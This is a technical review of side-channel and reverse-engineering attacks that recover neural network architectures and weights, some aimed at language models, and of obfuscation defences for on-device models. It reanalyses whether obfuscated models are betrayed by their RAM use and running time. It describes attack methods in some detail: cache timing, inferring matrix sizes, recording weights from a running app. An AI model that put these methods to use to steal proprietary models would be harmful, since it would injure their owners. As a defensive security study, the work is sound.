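On a chip where the CPU and GPU share memory, such delays should differ between layer types. The fully connected layer in the earlier example reads about 4 bytes of weights per multiply-add. The 3×3 convolution moves only about 0.01 bytes per multiply-add, counting weights, inputs and outputs, so it leaves much more memory bandwidth free. But *Memory DisOrder* and Motta's attack, both recent attacks of this kind, only recognized whole networks from a known set.

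Two older attacks went further by sharing a GPU with the victim. Liu and colleagues (2019) placed the attacker and the victim in separate virtual machines on one physical GPU and inferred what the victim was running. *Leaky DNN* (2020) exploited the way a GPU switches between programs. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, the attacker ran many small jobs on the victim's GPU, which made the victim's layers take longer and so allowed more measurements of each. NVIDIA's profiling tool recorded the effects of each switch on the attacker's own jobs. Neural networks trained on such records estimated the layer types, then the kernel sizes, strides and numbers of channels. Finally, the attacker corrected unlikely sequences using common design rules, such as the rule that pooling usually follows convolution.

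Mohammadi and colleagues report high precision for two networks, ZFNet and VGG-16. Both are simple chains of layers without the shortcuts and branches of later designs. The attack also needs the profiling tool, which newer drivers restrict. Li and colleagues assume the attacker gets around this by installing an older driver, which an ordinary program normally can't do.

*DynaMO*, a 2024 paper on a tool for obfuscating the models in mobile apps, warns that RAM and CPU usage might reveal an obfuscated model, citing Duddu, Liu and *Leaky DNN*. But Duddu and colleagues measured total running time, and the other two studies observed activity on a shared GPU. None of the three measured RAM or CPU usage. Patwari and colleagues' experiment supports the warning more directly, but it supports only the claim that such readings reveal a model's family.

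### Watching the cache

A processor's cache is a small, fast memory for recently used code and data, and programs on the same chip usually share part of it. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker's program removes a function's code from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to read the code again. A fast read means the victim used the function in the meantime. This works only if both programs share one copy of the code in memory, as they often do when they use the same library.

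Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to TensorFlow. They monitored eight functions that correspond to parts of a network, such as convolution, pooling, ReLU and the merging of two branches. Each call revealed one part, and the order of the calls revealed the sequence. These functions belong to the general part of the framework, so according to Hong and colleagues the attack also works when a GPU does the arithmetic. The calls also don't depend on the machine's speed, so the attacker can prepare on a different computer.

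The attack counted the parts of each kind almost correctly, averaging 1.1 to 2.3 errors out of 62 parts in VGG-19 and 2.3 to 2.9 out of 173 in ResNet-50. These figures ignore the order of the parts, so they are not layer error rates. Hong and colleagues corrected mistakes in the ResNet-50 sequence using the fact that ResNets repeat a few standard blocks. A new design would have fewer known patterns to use for such corrections. The function calls also don't reveal how many channels a layer has.

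Yan and colleagues obtained dimensions by watching the library that multiplies the matrices. Such libraries cut large matrices into blocks of a fixed, known size and work through them in loops. Counting the loops gives the size of a matrix to the nearest block, and timing the last blocks, which are smaller, gives the remainder. In OpenBLAS, the library they studied most closely, the last two blocks are equal in size. For one of the three dimensions, Yan and colleagues therefore calculate:

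size = (number of blocks − 2) × block size + 2 × (time of last block ÷ time of full block) × block size

If a full block has 100 rows and the attacker counts five blocks, the last of which takes 60% as long as a full one, the matrix has 3 × 100 + 2 × 0.6 × 100 = 420 rows.

The matrix sizes translate almost directly into layer dimensions. One matrix holds the weights, with a row for each output channel and K × K × C_in columns. For both of the layers that looked alike, it is 128 × 576. The attacker can tell them apart only by looking at the preceding layer:

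kernel size = √(columns of the weight matrix ÷ output channels of the preceding layer)

The kernel size is √(576 ÷ 64) = 3 if the preceding layer has 64 output channels, and 1 if it has 576. If the result isn't a whole number, the two layers aren't directly connected, which helps the attacker find shortcuts and branches. An unusually long pause between two multiplications is another clue, because adding two branches together takes extra time.

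An attacker can't use matrix sizes to tell a pooling layer from a convolution with a longer stride when both shrink the image by the same amount. For matrices smaller than two blocks, the attacker gets only a range of possible sizes. Even so, Yan and colleagues reduced the possible architectures for VGG-16 from more than 10^35 to 16. An attacker could train all 16 and keep the best. The starting number depends on what the attacker assumes about the network. Mohammadi and colleagues quote a much smaller one, 5.4 × 10^12, from the later version of the attack. That version also reduced the possibilities for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10^46 to 512.

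Yan and colleagues recovered the matrix sizes equally well with Prime+Probe, which doesn't need shared code. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks whether the victim has displaced any of it. *DeepCache* (2024), which Mohammadi and colleagues also describe, used Prime+Probe on networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. Compilers merge and rearrange operators, which makes the older attacks less effective, but the compiled programs still left patterns regular enough to reveal layer types and dimensions such as kernel size.

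### Watching memory traffic

Memory traffic is the data that moves between the chip and its main memory. Total RAM use shows how much memory a program has reserved, but not how often it reads or writes that memory. A layer that reuses memory reserved earlier produces traffic without changing the total.

DeepSniffer, an attack by Hu and colleagues, measured this traffic on a GPU. According to Gao and colleagues, it combined electromagnetic readings with a probe on the connections between the chips, so the attacker needed physical access. Hu and colleagues recorded how long each operator took and how much data it read and wrote, then used a neural network to turn this record into a sequence of layers. Li and colleagues describe the attack's accuracy on common architectures as very high.

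In an earlier attack, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) inferred a network's dimensions from the memory addresses that a special-purpose chip read and wrote while running it. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the boundary between two layers is visible because one layer writes its output to the addresses that the next layer reads. The chip reads the weights but never writes them, so their addresses are easy to recognize, and the length of each block of addresses gives the size of the data. The attacker then solves equations like the one for output height given earlier and uses each layer's running time to eliminate unlikely solutions. For AlexNet, 24 candidates remained.

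This works even if the chip encrypts everything it stores, because the addresses remain visible. The attacker could also distinguish the two look-alike layers, which differ only in input size, by seeing whether the chip reads a 0.8 MB or a 7.2 MB input.

### How much each signal adds

The attacks described so far used different networks, machines and scores, so their accuracies are hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested several signals under the same conditions. They were building a defence and needed realistic attackers to test it against, so they first measured how well those attackers did on undefended networks.

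They generated 6,000 random architectures for 32×32-pixel images and 6,000 for 224×224-pixel images, the usual size for ImageNet, a large public image collection. They ran each set on a different NVIDIA graphics card and recorded every operator with NVIDIA's profiling tool. Five neural networks of different sizes then learned to predict the layer sequence from the running time of each operator alone. Another five also received each operator's memory traffic, and a further five received cache counters as well. Separate models predicted the numbers of input and output channels of single convolutions. For these, Li and colleagues define a dimension error rate:

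dimension error = |c − c*| ÷ c* + |j − j*| ÷ j*

Here c and j are the predicted numbers of input and output channels, and c* and j* are the true ones. For the layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, a prediction of 69 and 138 would score about 0.16.

| Readings for each operator | LER, 32×32 images | LER, 224×224 images | Dimension error, 32×32 images | Dimension error, 224×224 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
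| Running time | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | about 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Running time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Running time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

For the larger images, each added signal cut the layer error rate (LER) by a factor of at least four. In a network of 50 layers, an LER of 0.3 means 15 corrections, 0.04 means two, and 0.004 usually means none. For small images, adding memory traffic lowered the LER for four of the five predictors but raised it slightly for the smallest one, from 0.095 to 0.100.

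Even in the first row, the attacker has much more information than total running time or processor load. They know exactly when each operator starts and ends, and therefore how many there are. The readings are also free of noise, because Li and colleagues took them directly from the profiling tool to simulate the strongest possible attacker. Someone with only RAM and CPU totals would first have to find the boundaries between operators.

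The error rates are also for random networks like those in the training data. Li and colleagues found that the predictors without cache counters did poorly on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, three standard designs for 224×224-pixel images. When they tested their defence on those designs, they used only predictors with cache counters. An LER of 0.03 to 0.04 on random networks therefore doesn't guarantee success on a particular real one.

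The dimension errors also don't reflect the difficulty of distinguishing a 3×3 layer with 64 input channels from a 1×1 layer with 576. Li and colleagues varied only the numbers of channels and set aside kernel size, stride and padding, on the grounds that these rarely change.

Gao and colleagues' 99% from clock speed seems surprising when Li and colleagues' predictors had an LER of 0.18 to 0.30 with exact operator times. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' predictors received only one time per operator, while Gao and colleagues had about a thousand readings per layer on average and could use the shape of the clock-speed curve. The networks and processors also differed.

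### Large language models

Nearly all these attacks targeted image classifiers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks recovering the weights or architecture among the most technically difficult ways to copy a language model. Mohammadi and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 2025, write that side-channel research has largely left transformers unexplored.

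In one respect a language model is an easier target. Most consist of many blocks with the same dimensions, so a few numbers describe nearly the whole architecture. The most important are the number of blocks L, called the depth, and the hidden dimension d, which is how many values represent each token as it passes from block to block. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula for the number of weights. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is approximately:

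weights = 2 × V × d + 13 × L × d²

For V = 128,000, d = 4,096 and L = 32, this gives 1 billion + 7 billion = 8 billion weights. An attacker who knows how many bytes each weight takes could estimate the total from a device's memory use. Depth and width would remain ambiguous here too, because a model with half as many blocks, each 1.41 times as wide, would have the same 7 billion weights in its blocks.

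Ellis and colleagues estimated depth, hidden dimension and number of weights for models on a remote server. Their attack, NightVision, needs no access to the machine. It uses the response time and the probability that the model assigned to each token it produced, which some commercial services report. A language model computes its scores for all possible next tokens from just d internal values. If the attacker collects scores for enough tokens after enough different prompts, the number of independent patterns among them reveals d. The attacker then sends long prompts of different lengths and fits the response times to:

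time = α + β × L × (prompt length)² × d

The constants α and β come from timing models whose designs are public. With d already estimated, the only unknown is L.

On 32 public models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights, the estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, which is equivalent to 17 blocks in a 32-block model. Errors often exceeded 100% for models below 3 billion weights, many of which are small enough to run on a phone. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per target, nearly all of them to estimate the hidden dimension. More timing measurements hardly improved the estimates of depth. Ellis and colleagues caution that they haven't tested the timing method across different server set-ups.

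Measurements on the machine itself can be more precise when the attacker already knows the candidates. Chaudhuri and colleagues first identified a transformer's family from GPU power and temperature, then determined its number of layers and attention heads, the parts of a block that determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one. For T5, a family of Google language models, they identified the number of heads with 100% accuracy. But they trained a classifier to choose among four known variants, so this is detailed fingerprinting rather than reconstruction of an unknown design.

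As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack that recovers every operator and dimension of an unknown model with billions of weights, whether from RAM and CPU usage or from the finer signals described here. Some newer attacks don't need to recover the architecture, because they start from a public model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to recover the text that a language model is generating on a small device. The attacker estimates the 2,048 internal values behind each token and multiplies them by the model's published vocabulary matrix to find the most likely token. The attacker must know which model is running, which fingerprinting could reveal.

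## What does obfuscating an on-device model hide?

The attackers described so far measure how a model runs because they can't look at the model itself. Attackers can often look directly at the model in a phone app, because everyone who installs the app receives a copy. Researchers developed model obfuscation to make that copy hard to read.

### Reading a model out of an app

Freely available tools can unpack an app, and the model is usually a separate file inside. In apps that use TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), the most popular framework for running networks on phones, this file contains the weights and a graph, which lists the layers with their settings and connections. The format is public, so an attacker can use ordinary software to turn the file into readable text and get the layer sequence, dimensions and weights without measuring RAM or CPU usage.

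A competitor could put the stolen model into its own app, and an attacker could use it to design inputs that fool the original. The most effective methods for designing these inputs need gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would change the output. TFLite doesn't calculate gradients, but attackers get round this by converting the file to another format or finding a similar public model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security on phones, describes Smart App Attack, which involves searching for the public model that a developer started from. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose models were adapted from public ones.

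Encrypting the file protects the model only until the app decrypts it, which it has to do before running the model. Huang and colleagues list several tools that copy the decrypted model out of memory.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. Half of the defences concerned the theft of models as intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks.

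### Five ways to disguise the file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that rewrites a TFLite model together with the software library that runs it. The file can then contain false information, as long as the altered library still performs the original calculation. The tool combines five techniques:

| Technique | What an inspector finds in the file | What the device executes |
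|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A random string instead of a layer's type | The usual code for that type, copied under the new name |
| Parameter encapsulation | A layer without weights | The same layer, with its weights stored in the library |
| Neural structure obfuscation | False output dimensions | The layer with its true dimensions |
| Shortcut injection | A connection that the original network lacks | The network without that connection |
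| Extra layer injection | A layer that the original network lacks | A trivial step that doesn't affect the result |

Renaming gives every layer its own name, even when two layers are of the same type. The 510 layers in the study's ten models had 50 type names before obfuscation and 510 names after it.

The shape of a layer's weights could still give its type away. An array of 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 numbers, for example, almost certainly belongs to a 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels. Parameter encapsulation therefore moves the weights into the compiled library. A fully connected layer normally calculates

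output = σ(weights × input + constants)

where σ is a function such as ReLU. The inspector finds only output = g(input), with no definition of g. This shrinks the model file to a few kilobytes, but the library grows by more than the file shrinks, because it needs separate code for every renamed layer. The total size rose by between 3 and 60 MB.

Neural structure obfuscation replaces each layer's listed output dimensions with random numbers or with the largest in the network. If three layers have four, two and one outputs, the file might list four for each. The library doesn't use the listed dimensions.

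The order of the layers is still visible at this point, so the last two techniques add false connections and false layers. Only the false layers require extra computation, which Zhou and colleagues kept to a minimum.

A similarity score from 0 to 1 measures how much the additions change a graph. Obfuscated graphs scored 0.86 on average against their originals with ten shortcuts and ten extra layers, and 0.67 with 30 of each. These scores are hard to interpret because different networks can also score highly against each other. The original graphs of a fruit-recognition model and a skin-cancer model scored 0.99. MiDaS, a large network that estimates distances in photographs, still scored 0.92 against its original after 30 additions of each kind. But the unaltered MiDaS scored 0.94 against MNASNet, an image classifier, so 0.92 isn't high enough to identify the right original.

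Zhou and colleagues tested their obfuscation tool against three programs that convert models to other formats, a method that reads the model file directly, and Smart App Attack. Without obfuscation, each converter succeeded on nine or ten of the ten models, direct reading on all ten, and Smart App Attack on eight. With all five obfuscation techniques applied, every attack failed on every model. The converters and direct reading also failed against each technique on its own. Smart App Attack was harder to stop. Parameter encapsulation on its own reduced its successes from eight to two, but the other techniques made no difference unless combined.

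Adding false shortcuts alone made every converter fail, which suggests that these tests partly measured compatibility. Converters translate standard files and tend to fail on anything unfamiliar, but a determined attacker could adapt them. Zhou and colleagues expected that such an attacker would have to work through the altered library by hand, with great effort, and recommended obfuscating the library's code too. They excluded side-channel attacks because these rarely yield an exact copy of a model.

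### Watching the program run

Mingyi Zhou led both the work on ModelObfuscator and the work that broke it. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the attack by observing the program while it ran. Its attack tool, DLModelExplorer, relies on the fact that even when the file is disguised, the device needs the correct weights in memory when it runs a layer, and a random name still has to lead to the right code.

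The attacker runs the model on a machine they control, using software that can record and alter a running program. False dimensions and false shortcuts offer little protection here, because the device doesn't use them. DLModelExplorer records each layer's weights when the layer receives them. To find extra layers, it replaces one layer at a time with a step that only copies its input, and if the model's output stays the same, the layer was fake.

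The tool then identifies the type of each real layer. For layers with weights, it compares the sizes of the input, weights and output, using much the same equation for output height that side-channel attackers use. For layers without weights, it feeds the recorded input to known operators until one produces the recorded output.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on the same ten models, protected by renaming, parameter encapsulation and extra layers. DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights, where an array counted as recovered only if every number in it was within 0.0001 of the original. It distinguished real layers from extra ones with 99.89% accuracy and identified 98.39% of layer types correctly. Structure similarity, which in this study depends on the share of operators the attack got wrong, was 0.98. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

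This attacker has far more access than a program that can only read a device's total RAM use. But the access is easy to get, since anyone can install the app on their own device.

MindSpore, another framework, can obfuscate a model so that it works properly only if the app supplies an extra value at run time. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can unpack the app and find that value too.

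### Scaling one layer and compensating in another

The earlier methods failed because the program restored the correct weights before using them. DynaMO, the defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed, multiplies one layer's weights by a number *a* and a later layer's by 1/*a*. The two changes cancel out, so the program can run without ever restoring the correct weights.

Suppose an input of 5 passes through two layers with a single weight each, 2 and 3:

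5 × 2 × 3 = 30

With a = 1/2, the weights become 1 and 6:

5 × 1 × 6 = 30

An attacker who records the running program finds the weights 1 and 6, and an intermediate result of 5 instead of 10. A simpler defence would multiply the intermediate result by 2 in a separate step, but the attacker could spot that step and use it to recover the original weight. DynaMO instead builds the correction into the second layer's weight.

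Most layers also add constants. If the first layer adds 4 and the second adds 1, the original result is (5 × 2 + 4) × 3 + 1 = 43. DynaMO halves the first constant and leaves the last one unchanged, which gives (5 × 1 + 2) × 6 + 1 = 43. In a longer chain, it multiplies the first layer's weights by a, the last layer's weights by 1/a, and every constant except the last by a, while the weights in between stay the same.

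This rule covers only layers that multiply and add, but in most image networks a ReLU follows many of the convolutions. Mathematically, an ordinary ReLU causes no problem, because halving a number before the ReLU has the same effect as halving it afterwards. A ReLU that also caps values, often at 6, does cause a problem. If the true value is 10, the capped ReLU outputs 6. If DynaMO has halved the value to 5, the cap doesn't change it, and doubling it later gives 10 instead of 6.

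DynaMO solves this by adding an extra layer after the capped ReLU. The layer multiplies by 1/a and then applies the cap again:

cap(cap(a × x) ÷ a) = cap(x), for a between 0 and 1

Here "cap" stands for the capped ReLU. With a cap of 6 and a = 1/2, the steps are:

| True value | Original output | Halved, then capped | Doubled | Capped again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
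| 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The method fails if a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a true value of 4 becomes 8, the cap cuts it to 6, and halving gives 3 instead of 4. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same construction, with a second capped ReLU after the compensating layer.

If DLModelExplorer replaces an extra layer with a copying step, the output now changes, just as it would for a real layer. DynaMO also picks the pairs of layers and the scaling factors at random, and it can scale the same layer several times.

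DLModelExplorer recovered 52.52% of the weights from models protected in this way, and structure similarity fell to 0.58. It recognized only 0.5% of the extra layers. The protection changed the models' outputs only by rounding errors, which were below a millionth of the largest output value.

### How much the attacker loses

DynaMO hides less of the architecture than the lower structure score suggests. For example, the percentages for MobileNet match an attack that named 30 of 31 operators correctly before DynaMO and 30 of 61 afterwards. The 30 extra layers account for the whole difference. The attacker apparently still identified nearly every real operator, but couldn't tell which ones were real. The effect varied between models, since PoseNet's score fell to 0.26, a larger drop than the extra layers can explain.

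The weight score has a similar problem because it counts a scaled array as lost, even though the attacker knows every number in it up to one common factor. The scaled network produces the same outputs as the original, so an attacker who correctly copied every layer and scaled weight would have a working model with some unnecessary layers.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) uses a criterion that would count such a copy as a success for the attacker. It judges a defence by how close the attacker's model comes to the original's accuracy. The defences it examines also disguise weights, but they make the correction inside an enclave, an area of the processor that other software can't read. In the simplest version, the device adds random numbers R to the weights W before multiplying them by the input X, and the enclave subtracts the error:

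X(W + R) − XR = XW

An attacker outside the enclave sees only W + R. DynaMO needs no special hardware, but it leaves both halves of its correction in a program that the attacker can inspect.

Scaling also preserves the ratios between the weights in a layer, and these ratios determine the weights' directions as vectors. Huang and colleagues' ArrowMatch attack compares the directions of disguised weights with those of weights in public models. It recovered private weights from language models that ran partly in an enclave. A similar comparison might work on DynaMO models adapted from public ones, though ArrowMatch did not target DynaMO.

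Huang and colleagues argue more generally that however a tool disguises the parts of a model, they must still together compute the original function when the app runs, which leaves traces in the running program that an attacker can work backwards from. This is a strong argument that obfuscation can't hide a model perfectly, but the attack may still be slow. Obfuscation can be worthwhile if it makes stealing the model cost more than training a new one.

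### Replacing the file with a program

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that removes the model file by turning a TFLite model into a C++ program.

The TFLite library contains code for many devices and number formats, and normally uses the model file to select what it needs. CustomDLCoder makes this selection in advance, extracting the code for each operator, filling in the settings and weights, and joining the pieces in the right order. A few settings depend on the device and aren't in the file, so the tool tries possible combinations until the new program's outputs match the original's. The finished program has no separate graph to inspect. In tests on 11 models, including GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the new programs' outputs were identical to the originals'.

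Zhou and colleagues considered format converters, methods of reverse engineering model files, Smart App Attack, and a tool that searches app packages for typical file types and keywords. The search tool found all 11 models protected by ModelObfuscator, because the apps still contained recognizable model files. It found none of the CustomDLCoder programs. Reverse engineering and Smart App Attack also failed against CustomDLCoder. The converters had no file to convert, so they didn't provide a real test.

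Unlike DLModelExplorer, none of these attacks observed the program while it ran. The program must still hold the weights and perform the layers' calculations, so a suitable version of DLModelExplorer might work. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding ordinary code obfuscation, which is easier to apply to a C++ program than to a model file.

CustomDLCoder changes memory use, although it was not primarily a defence against side channels. Peak RAM use fell by 68.8% on a workstation and 36.0% on a phone, because the program no longer had to load and interpret a graph. It also reserves memory at different times than TFLite does. Zhou and colleagues think this might hinder attacks that read RAM usage but expect the pattern of CPU use to stay the same, though they tested neither prediction.

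### Hardening compiled networks

Compilers such as TVM also turn networks into standalone programs, and decompilers try to reconstruct the network from the program's machine code. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested whether general-purpose code obfuscators could prevent this. They assumed an attacker who has the program, can run it, and can record every instruction it executes.

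Obfuscation did not protect the architecture in a test of four obfuscators on six compiled models. An extended version of BTD, a decompiler that analyses programs as they run, recovered 98.5% of the operators, including their types and dimensions.

Zhong and colleagues explain this by the unusual structure of compiled networks. Code obfuscators often add misleading branches or complicate arithmetic on whole numbers. A compiled network has hardly any branches that depend on the input, so a single run on random numbers executes all the relevant code. Its main calculations use fractional numbers, which one common obfuscation technique can't handle. The compiler also puts most operators in separate functions, and each operator calculates all its output values in a similar way, so an attacker can identify a whole operator by tracing the calculation of one value.

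Their own tool, NeuroShield, merges several operators into one function, adds fake operators, and reorders calculations so that the program finishes individual output values later.

NeuroShield adds checks that make the program run a fake operator when an intermediate value falls outside its normal range. Suppose that one value always lies between 1.5 and 2.5 when the model processes its training data. Inside that range, the program runs the real operator, such as a ReLU. Below 1.5 it runs a fake addition, and above 2.5 it runs a fake convolution. Normal inputs nearly always lead to the real operator, but the random numbers that BTD uses can lead to a fake one. A merged function can have up to 27 such paths.

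The table gives the share of functions that BTD recovered. The second group consists of two text models and ESM, a model of protein sequences.

| Protection | Three image models | Two text models and ESM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered calculations | 100% | 100% |
| Merged operators | 12.12% | 62.21% |
| Merged and fake operators | 3.03% | 47.18% |
| All three | 3.03% | 47.18% |

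The 3.03% is one function out of the 33 that remained after merging, down from 82. Reordering didn't prevent recovery, but it made BTD take roughly three to four times as long. Zhong and colleagues also tested DnD, a decompiler that examines code without running it. It recovered nothing from the image models under full protection, and they didn't try it on the others. Protection was weaker for the second group because transformers contain many operators that join different branches of the network and are hard to merge with their neighbours.

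The protection made programs take 7.8 to 36.1% longer to run. It can also reduce accuracy, because an unusual but genuine input can set off a fake operator. ESM's accuracy on test data fell from 89.31% to 85.96%, while the other models lost less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues attribute ESM's drop to its small training set and recommend widening the accepted ranges by about half.

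An attacker with realistic inputs would avoid most of the fake operators. Zhong and colleagues argue that such inputs are hard to guess, because users often process their data before the model receives it. This argument is less convincing for a phone app, since the attacker can give the app an ordinary photograph and record what reaches the model.

For the same reason, a protected model in normal use mostly executes its real operators, though NeuroShield has merged some and reordered their calculations. Zhong and colleagues didn't examine whether these changes alter a side-channel trace enough to mislead an attacker. Zhou and colleagues didn't test DynaMO against side-channel attacks either. They base their warning about RAM and CPU usage on how similar an obfuscated model's resource use is to the original's.

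## Does an obfuscated model still use resources in the same way?

In the DynaMO study, Zhou and colleagues warn that their tool may fail against side channels such as RAM and CPU usage because "the obfuscated model has a similar resource consumption pattern to the original models". They did not test this hypothesis, which could be wrong if obfuscation changes resource use more than they assume, or if the remaining similarity is too weak for an attacker to recognize the model.

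Their study reports the peak RAM use and running time of ten models before and after obfuscation, measured to show that DynaMO adds little overhead. These are peaks and totals rather than traces of usage over time, so they allow only a rough check.

### What each technique should change

RAM and CPU readings depend on what the device executes, regardless of what the model file contains. The table lists what each obfuscation technique should change, based on how it works.

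| Technique | Sizes of tensors | Operators executed | Peak RAM | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Same | Same | About the same | Same |
| Parameter encapsulation | Same | Same | About the same | Same or slightly shorter |
| Neural structure obfuscation | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Shortcut injection | Same | Same | Possibly higher | Same |
| Extra layers in ModelObfuscator | One more output per extra layer | More | Higher if the extra outputs stay in memory | Slightly longer |
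| Scaled weights in DynaMO | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Extra layers in DynaMO | One more output per extra layer | More | Higher if the extra outputs stay in memory | Slightly longer |
| Conversion to C++ with CustomDLCoder | Same | Same | Lower | Probably similar |
| Merged and fake operators in NeuroShield | Mostly the same | Mostly the real ones, in fewer functions | Unclear | 7.8 to 36.1% longer |

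DynaMO's main technique, scaling the weights of one layer and compensating in another, should not affect RAM or CPU usage, because neither depends on the values of the weights. Any change in resource use has to come from the extra layers and the modified library.

In the ModelObfuscator study, Zhou and colleagues measured several of these techniques separately on the same ten models. Average peak RAM rose from 62.2 to 64.5 MB with renaming, parameter encapsulation and neural structure obfuscation together. Adding up to 30 false shortcuts made practically no further difference, but adding extra layers raised the peak to 71.3 MB with ten layers, 75.2 MB with 20 and 81.9 MB with 30. Average running time barely changed, rising from 108.8 milliseconds per input for the original models to 110.2 with 30 extra layers.

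### A peak that ordinary use would not produce

Both studies measured peak RAM with the framework keeping every intermediate result until the end, so that differences in memory management wouldn't affect the comparison. A framework normally reuses that space.

In the earlier example of a four-step network (two convolutions, a pooling step and another convolution), the input and all the intermediate results add up to 5.2 MB, which is the peak if the framework keeps everything. With normal memory management, the framework frees each result after its last use, and the peak is 3.2 MB. If an obfuscation tool inserts a layer that copies the first convolution's 1.6 MB output, the peak rises to 6.8 MB when the framework keeps everything. It stays at 3.2 MB with normal memory management, because the copying step needs 1.6 MB for its input and 1.6 MB for its output. The published figures may therefore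 exaggerate how much extra layers add to the peak that an attacker would see.

False shortcuts, by contrast, might distort a memory trace more than the figures suggest. Some frameworks use the graph in the model file to decide how long to keep each result. If the file falsely lists the first convolution's output as an input to the last one, such a framework would keep those 1.6 MB for two more steps. Memory use on top of the weights would then be 2.4, 3.2, 3.6 and 2.8 MB, instead of 2.4, 3.2, 2.0 and 1.2 MB. This difference doesn't show up when memory is measured with every result kept anyway. It is unclear whether the modified TFLite library uses the graph in this way.

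### Matching ten models by peak RAM

With 20 extra layers, DynaMO raised average peak RAM by 28%, from 58.4 to 74.8 MB. ModelObfuscator with the same number of extra layers reached 72.8 MB, so DynaMO's own additions account for only 2 MB. MiDaS, the largest model, weighs heavily in the average, and its peak rose by just 11%. Peak RAM rose by at least half for five of the ten models and nearly doubled for the fruit-recognition model.

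Suppose an attacker has measured the ten original models and matches an obfuscated model to the original with the nearest peak. The last column of the table shows the result. Zhou and colleagues didn't do this matching, but it is calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Original peak (MB) | Peak with DynaMO (MB) | Nearest original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit recognition | 13.5 | 26.9 | MobileNet |
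| Skin cancer | 34.6 | 58.5 | EfficientNet |
| MobileNet | 23.9 | 39.2 | PoseNet |
| MNASNet | 37.7 | 56.3 | EfficientNet |
| SqueezeNet | 34.4 | 48.6 | EfficientNet |
| EfficientNet | 43.4 | 61.1 | EfficientNet (correct) |
| MiDaS | 253.8 | 281.4 | MiDaS (correct) |
| LeNet | 6.2 | 9.3 | LeNet (correct) |
| PoseNet | 38.8 | 58.5 | EfficientNet |
| SSD | 97.8 | 108.3 | SSD (correct) |

The attacker gets four out of ten right, compared with one in ten for guessing. The models stay in almost the same order of size, with a rank correlation of about 0.98, where 1 means the two orders are identical. The other matches fail because DynaMO raises every peak, and half of the original peaks lie between 34 and 44 MB, so a shift of 15 or 20 MB is enough to move a model past the original peaks of several others.

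An attacker who knows about the shift can correct for it. Subtracting the average increase of 16.4 MB from each obfuscated peak before matching gives seven correct answers. The result is the same if the correction for each model uses only the average increase of the other nine models.

The attacker could do better by collecting reference measurements from obfuscated models. Both tools are publicly available, so anyone can run a public model through them. The tools make random choices, so two obfuscated copies of one model may use different amounts of memory, but an attacker could measure many copies to learn how much they vary. The DynaMO study's figures for ModelObfuscator can serve as such references. Matching each DynaMO peak to the closest of them correctly identifies eight of the ten models. The exceptions are the skin-cancer model and PoseNet, which both peak at 58.5 MB with DynaMO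 and are closest to EfficientNet's reference.

Eight out of ten is probably too optimistic, because the references and the targets come from the same study and may share the same extra layers. The ModelObfuscator study reports its own peaks for the ten models with 20 extra layers. Using those peaks as references gives only five correct matches.

Even the unobfuscated models differ in peak memory use between the two studies. The skin-cancer model peaked at 49.5 MB in the ModelObfuscator study and at 34.6 MB in the DynaMO study. An attacker who matches the original models in one study to the same models in the other gets only four out of ten right, no more than with obfuscation, so the poor result for DynaMO models is weak evidence that obfuscation hides anything. A single peak does not identify a model reliably unless the attacker closely reproduces the victim's set-up.

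### Running time

The running times fit the hypothesis better. Average time per 1,000 inputs rose about 1% on a Xiaomi phone with an ARM64 processor, from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds, and about 4% on an x86-64 workstation, from 100.9 to 104.9 seconds.

Matching each obfuscated model to the original with the nearest running time correctly identifies nine out of ten on the phone and all ten on the workstation. The one error is PoseNet, which took 44.7 milliseconds per input with DynaMO. The unprotected PoseNet took 43.8 and the unprotected skin-cancer model took 45.5, so the skin-cancer model is closer by 0.1 milliseconds. On the workstation, the running times of these two models differ, at 117.9 and 87.7 milliseconds with DynaMO, although their peak RAM is identical.

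Zhou and colleagues averaged over thousands of inputs, so an attacker who sees only a few runs would have noisier measurements. The attacker's reference times might also come from a machine in a slightly different state. The ModelObfuscator and DynaMO studies used workstations with the same processor, memory and operating system, but EfficientNet took 81 milliseconds in the first study and 100 in the second. With the unprotected models from the ModelObfuscator study as references, eight of the ten DynaMO models still match.

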